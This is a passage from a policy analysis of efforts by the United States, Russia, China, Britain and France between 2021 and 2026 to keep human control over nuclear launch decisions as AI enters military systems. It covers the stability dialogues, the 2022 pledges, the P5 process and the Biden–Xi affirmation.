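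The evidence that the September talks covered AI is thinner. As the meeting began, The Moscow Times' *US, Russia Launch Discreet New Round of Talks in Geneva* (2021) carried a Swiss news agency's report that the delegations were expected to discuss AI. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, later described the discussion in some detail and mentioned hypersonic and other precise non-nuclear weapons, "including unmanned systems". Such systems may use AI, but remotely piloted drones are also unmanned. Leonor Tomero, who had recently been a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy, wrote in December that the dialogue covered emerging technologies "such as space and cyber", but did not mention AI. The Congressional Research Service (2021) said only that the agenda "could also include" emerging technologies.

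According to one participant, AI came up at least once in talks between the full delegations. There is no evidence that either government made a proposal about it or assigned it to a working group. The second group's title, which referred to capabilities and actions, was broad enough to cover AI, since warning software is a capability and a change in launch procedures is an action.

The working group's title was also broad enough to cover almost any other subject. On 10 December, Ryabkov said that one "action with strategic effects" that belonged on the agenda was NATO's eastward expansion. The wording that left room for AI therefore also allowed Russia to raise the dispute over European security, which soon displaced everything else.

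Cyber operations were better placed because they had their own channel. Romashkina describes separate consultations between Russia's Security Council and the US National Security Council, which had held five rounds of varying formality by early 2022. She complains that the Americans used them to talk about ransomware gangs and ignored Russia's requests to discuss attacks on military command systems. But the July stability talks had covered cyber only as it related to nuclear weapons and had left out ransomware, so the Americans may have been dividing the subject between the two forums.

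### The suspension

In mid-December 2021 Ryabkov handed an American official two draft agreements, one with the United States and one with NATO. They would have barred NATO from expanding eastward, kept American nuclear weapons out of Europe and banned intermediate-range missiles from places where they could reach Russia. NATO officials rejected the NATO draft, but Sullivan said Washington was willing to negotiate on the basis of the one with the United States.

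The dialogue's third session, on 10 January 2022, dealt with these demands while Russian troops gathered near Ukraine. The two governments called the session "extraordinary" because the working groups had not yet met, as Wan explains in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, SIPRI's review of 2022. The Americans were open to discussing limits on military exercises and on missiles in Europe, both of which overlapped with the Russian drafts. The two sides found no basis for negotiating over NATO's enlargement.

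Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the United States paused the dialogue within two days. Jenkins later gave the invasion as the only reason. In April, a Russian foreign ministry official, Vladimir Yermakov, said the dialogue was formally "frozen" and could resume once Russia completed its operation in Ukraine, according to The Business Standard's *Russia says strategic stability dialogue with US 'frozen,' TASS reports*.

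AI had nothing to do with the suspension, and the delegations had barely begun to discuss it, so the suspension is not evidence that adding AI overloads a nuclear dialogue. It does support a more modest worry about issue linkage, since any work the second group might have done on AI would have stopped with the rest of the dialogue in February 2022.

Some narrower arrangements lasted longer. Russia gave notice under New START before it first tested its Sarmat missile on 20 April 2022, and the two countries exchanged data on their forces in March and September. In March their militaries also opened a line to prevent accidental clashes around Ukraine. Like the cyber notices of 2013, these arrangements had a limited purpose, and both governments could use them without settling their wider dispute. An agreement to notify each other of AI-related incidents might also have survived for a while,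 but nobody had proposed one.

### Russia's refusal to separate arms control from the war

Both presidents soon said they wanted to talk. In June 2022 Biden wrote that the United States "must continue to engage Russia on issues of strategic stability" while holding it to account for the war, and Putin said later that month that Russia was open to dialogue. Their officials were less hopeful. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said on the day of Biden's letter that it was hard to see how Moscow would take American diplomacy seriously. Putin's spokesman said there were no tangible plans for a meeting.

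The remaining treaty work then broke down in stages. Neither country had inspected the other's bases since March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States moved to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American sites. The United States replied that it would not discuss a successor treaty until inspections resumed. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's implementing commission in Cairo at the last minute. Ryabkov explained that arms control "can't be immune to what is happening around", according to PBS's *Russia says nuclear talks with U.S. delayed amid differences, tension over Ukraine*.

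On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, although Moscow said it would keep to the treaty's limits. Arms Control Today's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* treats this as the latest in a series of setbacks that began with the invasion of Ukraine. The limits still mattered, because Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the ceiling. But without inspections the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether Russia was complying. Over the treaty's first 11 years the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 23,000 notifications.

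Sullivan made the main American offer on 2 June 2023. "Rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences", he said, the United States was ready to discuss at once how to manage nuclear risks after New START, according to Military Times' *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post treaty* (2023). He was proposing compartmentalization, in which talks on one subject continue regardless of the rest of the relationship. Washington followed up in September with a diplomatic note suggesting ways forward. Russia rejected the note three months later, citing American support for Ukraine, Stewart said in Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024).

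The United States argued that the two largest nuclear powers owe it to everyone, themselves included, to keep talking about nuclear danger however bad their relations are. Lavrov replied that nobody could discuss strategic stability while ignoring the West's part in the war. That position is coherent for a government that counts NATO's enlargement and American arms deliveries among the chief threats to its security, and it also gave Moscow leverage. Stewart accused Russia of using the American attachment to New START as "some sort of blackmail" over Ukraine. She represented the other side of the dispute, but the order of events fits her account fairly well. Washington had weakened its own argument, though, by stopping the dialogue over the war and then making talks on a new treaty conditional on inspections.

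The dialogue might well not have produced an agreement even in peacetime. In 2013, before the crisis over Crimea, Putin turned down Barack Obama's offer of talks on cutting strategic forces by a further third. In 2020 the Trump administration insisted on including China in arms control talks, but China refused. The United States and Russia had also been arguing over missile defence since before 2013.

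New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had not begun talks on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026). Within days, Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, promised "new dialogue and new formats" but gave no timetable. In April, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on first steps, "including on transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing". He did not mention AI. Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing.

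## The American, British and French declarations of 2022

After February 2022 the United States had no stability dialogue with Russia, but it could still make promises about its own forces. That summer it joined Britain and France in a pledge that humans would control the steps leading to any use of their nuclear weapons. An American commission had proposed a narrower pledge the year before. Congress and two presidents have since restated the American commitment, each in slightly different words.

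### The commission's proposal

The proposal comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise on AI and national security, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led it. The commissioners asked the United States to state publicly that decisions to authorise nuclear use must "only be made by humans", to include the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, and to press Russia, China and other nuclear states to issue similar statements.

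The 2022 declarations required no change in American practice. A 2020 Pentagon handbook already stated that any use of nuclear weapons needed the president's explicit authorisation.

The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but they still expected them to make rivals worry less about a surprise attack by an American machine. They also expected governments that trusted each other not to automate launch to have less reason to automate it themselves. They wrongly called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so even a believable promise changes nothing. The situation they described is closer to an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, so an unverified promise can help if the other side believes it.

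In a footnote, the commissioners conceded that a political agreement would probably not sway a government that trusts machines more than people to carry out launch orders. They thought that offering such a government a pledge would at least draw attention to its irresponsible behaviour. The Soviet designers who trusted their warning algorithm over its operators had a similar preference for machines.

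The commission also opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, arguing that Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. It still asked Moscow for the nuclear pledge, which required less of the United States. A ban would have made the country give up weapons it wanted, but the pledge ruled out only a system it had no plans to build, so a false promise from Moscow would have done it little harm.

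The commissioners also asked Washington to raise AI in its stability dialogue with Russia, as American officials did in July 2021, and to start an equivalent dialogue with China. They hoped these talks would lead to a standing dialogue on military AI alone.

### Three versions in five months

Britain made the first of the three declarations on 15 June 2022, when its government published a defence AI strategy that promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The strategy strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The government kept open the option of using AI in those systems. It thought AI might drive escalation at machine speed, but might also make miscalculation less likely by giving leaders better modelling. "Political control" is the loosest wording of the three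 declarations, because it implies that political leaders stay in charge but does not specify which steps a person has to carry out.

Six weeks later France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the NPT Review Conference in New York. In the seventh of its nine risk-reduction measures, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "sovereign" indicates that each government decides for itself. The paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies equally to older automation such as the Soviet Perimeter system.

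The U.S. Department of Defense followed with the American version in October, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). It promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The promise ends a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch, which does not mention AI either, and follows assurances that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert.

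The Pentagon made three changes to the joint wording. It replaced "control and involvement" with "in the loop", which is stricter because an officer who could only cancel a countdown would arguably have met the earlier standard. It named the president as the person who decides. It also extended the commitment to decisions to end nuclear use, so that a machine could neither start a nuclear war nor continue one on its own.

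The joint paper's passage on dialogue between states with and without nuclear weapons closely follows the British strategy of June, while its pledge on human control is much closer to the Pentagon's review. The joint paper and the review also promise, in identical words, a deliberate process in which leaders have "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". The review contained the affirmation the commission had asked for, but the wording covered more than the launch decision and did not mention AI.

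### What "informing and executing" adds

If a pledge requires human control only over the decision to launch, a leader could order in advance that a machine fire if its sensors detect nuclear explosions on home territory. The leader could fairly claim that a human had made the decision. A pledge that also requires human control over executing the decision rules this out, because people must control the critical steps between the order and the launch.

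The word "informing" extends the promise to the earlier steps in which a leader learns of an attack and hears the options. Without it, software could handle everything up to the recommendation that the leader accepts or rejects. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, list several risks of this: AI models confidently generate false information, attackers can compromise them, and operators may trust them too much or, when speed matters, too little.

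Saltini and Pan borrow a method from nuclear reactor safety, in which engineers map each sequence of failures that could end in an accident and estimate its probability. In one of their examples, an AI system produces false data about a threat. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for a recommendation to strike.

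A hypothetical example shows how much the operators matter. If false data appeared once a year, and the backups and the operators each missed one case in a thousand, a false recommendation would reach the leader about once in a million years. If the operators accepted whatever the software displayed, one would reach the leader about once in a thousand years. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch below one in ten million per year. To meet that standard, the leader would have to reject more than nine in ten false recommendations in the first case and more than 9,999 in 10,000 in the second.

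Saltini and Pan think such pledges create a false sense of security, because requiring a human at a given step does not establish how often that human catches the error. They want governments to set a maximum risk and test their systems against it, although they accept that confident estimates may be impossible. But the arithmetic supports the 2022 wording over a promise about launch alone, since only the wider wording requires anyone to be involved before the recommendation reaches the leader. A witness similarly warned in evidence to the UK Parliament that human control over the use of nuclear weapons is not enough without attention to the information behind it. The British formula of June 2022 has no equivalent of "informing".

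The wider wording still leaves room for many uses of AI. The commission had recommended using it for early warning and for combining data from several sensors, partly to eliminate false detections. General Cotton of US Strategic Command has said it could automate data collection and speed up data sharing with allies. Such uses seem compatible with the pledge if officers can see what the software has done and consult the sensors separately. Filtering out false alarms is harder to reconcile with the pledge, because software that discards an alarm before any officer sees it has arguably taken an action critical to informing the president without a human in the loop. The three governments did not list the actions they regard as critical.

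### Why these governments went first

The three countries gave up little by making the pledge, which their joint paper described as "consistent with long-standing policy". The Pentagon's review explains why the United States could accept it. The review states that American forces are meant to survive a first attack, so the country does not rely on launching while one is under way, and that in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time for full deliberation. A government less sure that its weapons would survive has more to lose by insisting on human judgement at every step.

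They also wanted a contrast with Russia, which had invaded Ukraine five months earlier. The joint paper opens by condemning Russia's "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric" and urging Moscow to recommit to the January 2022 statement in which the P5 leaders affirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. The contrast with China was milder. The Pentagon complained in its review that it had made little progress on strategic dialogue with Beijing despite consistent efforts.

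The commission had wanted Russia and China to make the same promise, and Britain had invited other nuclear states to match its own. But the three governments put their joint pledge in a paper that denounced Russia, which made it awkward for Moscow to endorse their text.

The remaining audience was the large majority of NPT members without nuclear weapons. Article VI of the treaty obliges its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, and in 2022 the nuclear-weapon states had few results to show. The three governments presented their list as a way to carry forward the January statement consistently with Article VI, and offered to help identify measures that the conference could endorse. They added that reducing risks does not replace the duty to disarm. Richard Johnson, the Pentagon official who oversaw the Nuclear Posture Review, said the Biden administration also wanted, more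 broadly, to regain a leading role in arms control and risk reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden's Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies* (2022).

Russia blocked the conference's outcome document that August, so the NPT parties did not jointly endorse the measures. At the 2026 conference, the European Union welcomed "recent progress" on human control and cited the three states' 2022 commitment as an example. France belongs to the EU and most of the other members are American allies, so this is weak evidence of how other states viewed the pledge.

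### The pledge in later policy and law

Britain and France have kept closer to their 2022 wording than the United States has. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, later repeated the promise of "human political control" almost unchanged, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*. France referred to the joint commitment in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference.

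In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, it explicitly prohibited using AI to get around existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. The relevant sentences in the joint paper and the Nuclear Posture Review had set out what humans would do and did not mention AI, whereas the memorandum restricted what American officials could do with AI. It protected the launch protocols without describing them. A later president can revoke a memorandum of this kind without asking Congress.

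Two months later, Congress enacted its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes the central passage, under which AI "should not compromise" the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a launch order.

Section 1638 is narrower than the Nuclear Posture Review because it covers executing the president's decisions and validating messages from command authorities, but not "informing" those decisions. Software that assessed an attack warning without human help could therefore comply with section 1638 but break the Pentagon's promise. The law's "should not" is also weaker than the Pentagon's "will". On execution, however, the law is at least as strict, because "positive" action means that a person must act for a launch to go ahead, and failing to cancel it would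 not count. The law also remains in force under a new president unless Congress changes it.

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, restored the reference to informing. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, it promised that a human would always be "in the loop" both for informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and for executing them. The wording is nearly the same as in Biden's review but omits "all actions critical to". The omission could widen the promise by extending it beyond critical actions, or narrow it, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough, rather than a human at every critical action. Nothing suggests that the administration intended either change, and it may only have been shortening the sentence.

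The United States also continued to contrast itself with its rivals after the change of president. At the conference on 1 May, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, cited the new report as evidence of American openness (United States, 2026). He called on Russia and China to show their commitment to disarmament talks "not just with words, but with action".

The promise about ending nuclear use may soon matter more. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon plans to revise its guidance on nuclear employment, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. A president who ordered a limited strike would have to decide whether to order another or stop, probably with incomplete information about the first strike's effects. It would be tempting to use AI to inform each of those decisions quickly.

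## Human control in the P5 process, 2009–2026

After their 2022 declarations on human control, the three Western governments wanted Russia and China to make the same promise. The P5 process was the obvious place to ask, because all five governments discuss nuclear policy there. By late 2026 each had commented publicly on human control, but not jointly, and no published account of their meetings mentioned AI.

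### How the five consult

In February 2008, Britain's defence secretary proposed the first meeting, which the five held in London in September 2009. According to the official texts in the NPT Briefing Book's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), they discussed how to verify disarmament and share information about their nuclear doctrines.

The five countries take turns coordinating the process, each for about a year. The coordinator convenes meetings and suggests topics but cannot impose anything, because the five work by consensus. Countryman (2025), a former American assistant secretary of state who took part in the process, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* that disagreements over dates, venues, agendas and the rank of participants have long given governments an excuse to avoid more intensive talks.

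Much of the work is deliberately modest. In 2011 the five set up a working group, led by China, to write a glossary of nuclear terms so that their officials would mean the same thing by the same word. The first edition appeared in 2015, and the five endorsed a second in December 2021. They also brief one another on their doctrines, meaning when and why each might use nuclear weapons. In 2021 they called these briefings "a tangible risk reduction measure". That description is generous, because the talks do not change anyone's forces, but a government that understands a rival's doctrine is less likely to misread its behaviour in a crisis.

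The best-known result came on 3 January 2022, when the five leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had used in the 1980s. Countryman recalls that each government insisted on adding text that weakened it. In one addition, each of the five said it would maintain and strengthen its national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. That phrase would include a launch by a machine that nobody had ordered to fire, so this pledge is the closest the five have come to a joint statement on human control.

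The New Agenda Coalition, a group of countries that press for disarmament, welcomed the leaders' statement but warned that risk reduction with no link to disarmament feeds "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". The same objection could apply to a pledge on AI. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement.

### Why the output has been thin

The invasion nearly ended senior contact. The under-secretaries and deputy ministers who lead the process last met in December 2021. Over the next three years, officials two ranks lower met less often and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some of them told Countryman that their talks were often more substantive than the senior ones, and for a time the lower-level talks were the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Russia coordinated the process in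 2023 and 2024 and convened a meeting in Riyadh in February 2024, two months after rejecting the American offer of bilateral arms control talks.

The process was already slow before the war. France had planned to host a conference in 2017, but the five did not hold their next one until January 2019, in Beijing. Their conferences repeatedly supported a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear weapons, but negotiations on it have still not begun. Because the five act by consensus, they can repeat what they already agree on but have no way to press a reluctant government to go further.

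A government can also use the P5 process to avoid other talks. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Countryman writes that China resists direct security talks with the United States and presents its participation in the process as an adequate substitute for them. He finds "virtually no visible accomplishments" in the process in recent years.

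### Proposals to add AI

In June 2023, Jake Sullivan offered Russia talks on a successor to New START and, in the same speech, made a proposal to all of the P5 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, 2023). He suggested that they begin by notifying one another of missile launches, a small step that he said could build momentum for others. The first he named was keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons, followed by crisis lines between the five capitals and then openness about doctrine and budgets.

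The Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human. That is firmer than what Sullivan said. He listed human control among several areas where the P5 "could take further steps", and mentioned AI only later in the speech.

Sullivan's sequence was also awkward because it put launch notifications ahead of a human-control pledge. He complained in the same speech that China declined to provide such notifications. China might have accepted the pledge, which, unlike a notification, reveals nothing about a country's forces.

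In May 2024 another American official, Paul Dean, asked for the pledge on its own. He said a statement from China and Russia matching the Western ones would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China made a statement with the United States in Lima that November, outside the P5 process.

Experts went further than the officials. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reported on confidential discussions among specialists from all five countries, which the US State Department's arms control bureau had funded. All five governments accepted the idea of humans in the loop, but it was unclear how far they agreed on what it meant. Saltini proposed that the five quickly agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk AI, such as large language models, into nuclear command systems.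 This would go much further than a pledge about the launch decision, because it would restrict the software that informs a leader and require the five to have a common way of deciding which models count as high-risk.

A second unofficial group, the Normandy P5 Initiative, met in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024. Its organisers' summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), lists several suggestions for the official process:

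- add AI terms to the glossary, partly because talking about terminology would get a discussion started;
- give the subject to an experts' track that the five had recently set up;
- write joint guidelines against AI systems that might launch a pre-emptive strike automatically on the strength of a prediction.

One of the group's stricter observations was that neural networks, the technology behind language models and most modern image recognition, should not be used in military systems at all. It is hard to imagine any of the five governments accepting this. The organisers noted that the experts had disagreed on several points and that the summary was not a consensus document.

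The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of the same meetings, called for a joint declaration by the five to follow the one of January 2022. It would cover decision support and communications as well as the launch decision. The leaders could issue a short statement and leave the details to officials, or officials could put AI on the regular P5 agenda and work up to a declaration. The institute thought a declaration "should be achievable" because the five had already made such statements individually or in small groups. This was only loosely true of Russia in February 2025. Two months earlier, Moscow had told the UN that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it was commenting on weapons in general.

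### What the coordinators did with the subject

The institute also stated that the official process did not discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The public accounts of the meetings are consistent with this, but they are very short. Russia's press releases on its 2024 meetings in Riyadh and Geneva name no subjects. China convened experts from the five in Dubai on 4 December 2024, less than three weeks after Xi and Biden had affirmed human control in Lima, and reported a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines". An official could have raised AI under that heading, but China's account does not mention it.

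Countryman had urged China to be more ambitious when it took over as coordinator, and in March 2025 he urged Britain to do the same. He wanted nine or ten meetings a year, with no government able to veto a subject. The subjects he listed included extending the Chinese–American principle on human control to all five states and putting it into practice. Britain became coordinator that September. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, Britain reported two meetings, on doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce that risk.

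### Russian and Chinese positions

Russia moved closer to the others in its report to the 2026 conference. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter's close reading of the report, quotes Russia as saying that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". Russia called this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broader than the launch decision and might include early warning and targeting, but Russia does not specify in the quoted passage which steps need a human.

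In the same report, Russia explained why it would not take such matters to the P5. It argued that measures to reduce nuclear risk cannot be separated from the wider security situation and would achieve nothing at present. It complained about NATO's nuclear sharing and a "radical deepening of coordination" among Europe's nuclear states, Britain and France. Moscow sees the P5 as three allies who plan together, plus China and Russia. Russia also doubted that more transparency reliably lowers risk, and warned that an ill-considered policy could raise it.

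Russia listed measures that it would maintain, including notifications, communication lines and the practice of not aiming missiles at other states in peacetime. It therefore accepts existing risk reduction arrangements but refuses to negotiate new ones in the P5, though it still attends meetings. Signing a joint AI statement would be an exception to Russia's declared policy, but perhaps an easy one to make, since Moscow has already offered the substance of such a statement on its own.

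China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, quoted by the Arms Control Association, calls it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". This language covers weapons in general. China's commitment on nuclear decisions is the one Xi made with Biden.

China publicly justifies staying out of nuclear negotiations by citing the small size of its arsenal. In February 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China's forces were "not in the same league" as the largest ones and that expecting China to join three-way talks with Washington and Moscow was neither fair nor realistic. This argument makes sense for limits on warheads but hardly applies to a promise that humans will make launch decisions, which would not require China to give up any weapons.

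Two other factors probably matter more. First, China links nuclear talks to its other disputes. Davenport notes that it cited American arms sales to Taiwan when it broke off bilateral talks on nuclear risk in July 2024. Second, China has proposed a different joint pledge. It circulated a paper asking all nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but Countryman says China has not discussed the paper in substance with the others.

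These Russian and Chinese objections are reasons not to engage with the United States and its allies on nuclear issues in general, and none is about AI. They apply to AI proposals only because those proposals are raised in a nuclear forum.

### The meetings of 2026

When New START expired in February 2026, the Trump administration began to describe the P5 as a possible forum for negotiating a replacement that would include China. A senior State Department official met a Russian delegation in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day. In AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026), the official called these talks "a little bit more substantive" than earlier ones in Washington and said that "the next logical, natural step" was to bring the matter to the P5, but that this was only one possibility. AFP's account does not mention AI.

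A month later, members of Congress asked Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, whether Washington had sought direct talks with Russia or China. According to Countryman, DiNanno could say only that Washington planned to work through the P5. Christopher Yeaw said on 29 April that Washington had made its proposals on transparency, risk reduction and testing "among the P5" as well as to Russia and China.

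The other Western governments had similar priorities. On 27 April the French foreign minister said that year's P5 talks should cover strategic risks, a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons, the nuclear test ban treaty and, eventually, strategic stability. On 1 May France, Britain and the United States proposed P5 talks on monitoring nuclear tests to detect explosions of any size.

The five met in New York in the week of 5 October, with France as coordinator. Diplomats disclosed this anonymously, and no government has described what happened, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In a public presentation at the UN on 8 October, Yeaw again accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. Several diplomats called the presentation "confrontational". That made the prospects for the talks on test monitoring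 look poor.

None of the subject lists that governments published in 2026 includes AI. The heading "risk reduction" could cover it, and someone may have raised it in private. But the Arms Control Association found in July that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice. Most likely, AI was no more than a side issue and the Americans cared far more about testing.

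### Whether this is the right forum

All five states already say that humans are in control, so a joint statement would not require any of them to change its forces or admit an inspector. They could negotiate it at meetings they already hold. It would also commit Russia and China to the same wording as France, the United Kingdom and the United States, a commitment they do not currently have.

The Western pledge of 2022 extends to informing and executing a nuclear decision, while Biden and Xi affirmed human control only for the decision itself. Because the P5 work by consensus, a joint statement would most likely adopt the narrower version. China cites its attendance at P5 meetings as a reason not to discuss the subject directly with Washington, and it might cite that statement in the same way.

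The routine talks on doctrine may be more useful for AI than a declaration. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). A Chinese or Russian official could reasonably ask in a P5 meeting what that means for early warning, and an American could ask the same in return. The glossary might also help, because Russia objects to several Western terms for human control on the grounds that international law does not define them, and the glossary group's job is to define terms. Its first edition took four years, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months. However, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the relevant pace is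 that of military adoption, which is much slower than that of the technology itself.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but are not part of the P5 process. This is a serious gap, because India and Pakistan have some of the strongest reasons to automate, given their very short warning times. Both have separately endorsed human control. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to accept the principle. The Arms Control Association's survey lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. The P5 process could not easily admit any of the four, because its membership is based on the NPT, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. The Future of Life Institute proposes that the five agree first and then invite the others.

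Forums larger than the P5 may not include the nuclear-armed states. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine had boycotted the conference.

AI companies do not take part in the P5 process either. Governments can keep a promise about who gives the launch order without a developer's help, but the companies' absence would matter for Saltini's moratorium or for the common testing standards that the Geneva experts wanted. A military that adapts a commercial model depends on the developer for knowledge of how the model was trained and where it fails. Perry World House sees an advantage in these commercial origins, since some of the industry's testing practices are already public and the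 five states could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Diplomats who specialise in warheads and test bans would still need others to tell them which of those practices are sound.

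## From the Geneva AI talks to the Biden–Xi affirmation, 2023–2024

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held rare talks on nuclear arms control, and their presidents agreed that government experts should also discuss AI. The AI talks took place in May 2024. Neither group of officials had met again by July, when China suspended the nuclear consultations over American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi Jinping joined Joe Biden in affirming that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published the statement as part of their cooperation on AI, which may be why China could accept it.

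### November 2023

The nuclear officials met in Washington on 6 November. Mallory Stewart led the American delegation, and Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's director-general of arms control, led the Chinese one. The Americans hoped to learn more about China's growing arsenal, but a senior American official complained that they had learned nothing new. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) thinks the Chinese were disappointed too, because they saw no sign that Washington would stop treating their country as a strategic competitor. SpaceWar reported that in January a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on risk reduction.

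On 15 November Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. They endorsed talks on the risks of advanced AI and restored high-level military contacts, which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They made no statement about AI and nuclear weapons.

### The Geneva meeting

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team that also included the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on advanced chips. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government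 listed its defence ministry among the participants.

The official summaries describe a polite meeting at which each side raised a complaint. The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protested American restrictions on their AI industry, according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The governments issued no joint statement.

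Four people who attended the talks gave a blunter account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Their suspicion is understandable, since the United States was already limiting the chips China could buy.

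*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. The lists of agencies only partly support this, because China also sent its science and industry ministries. The paper also says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's summary mentions such uses.

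On the day of the talks, Paul Scharre, an American specialist in military AI, suggested strict human control over nuclear weapons as a more modest goal. He called it "a low bar to clear" and pointed out that China had not matched the American pledge of 2022 (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted the American text, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024 and the Chinese one, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, in July. These resolutions are not binding, so supporting them required little of either government.

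### The suspension of July 2024

On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian confirmed that China was declining a second round of nuclear consultations, as the United States had complained. He said that arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that China would therefore "hold off discussion" of a new round (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He added that China was ready to keep communicating on arms control if the United States respected China's core interests.

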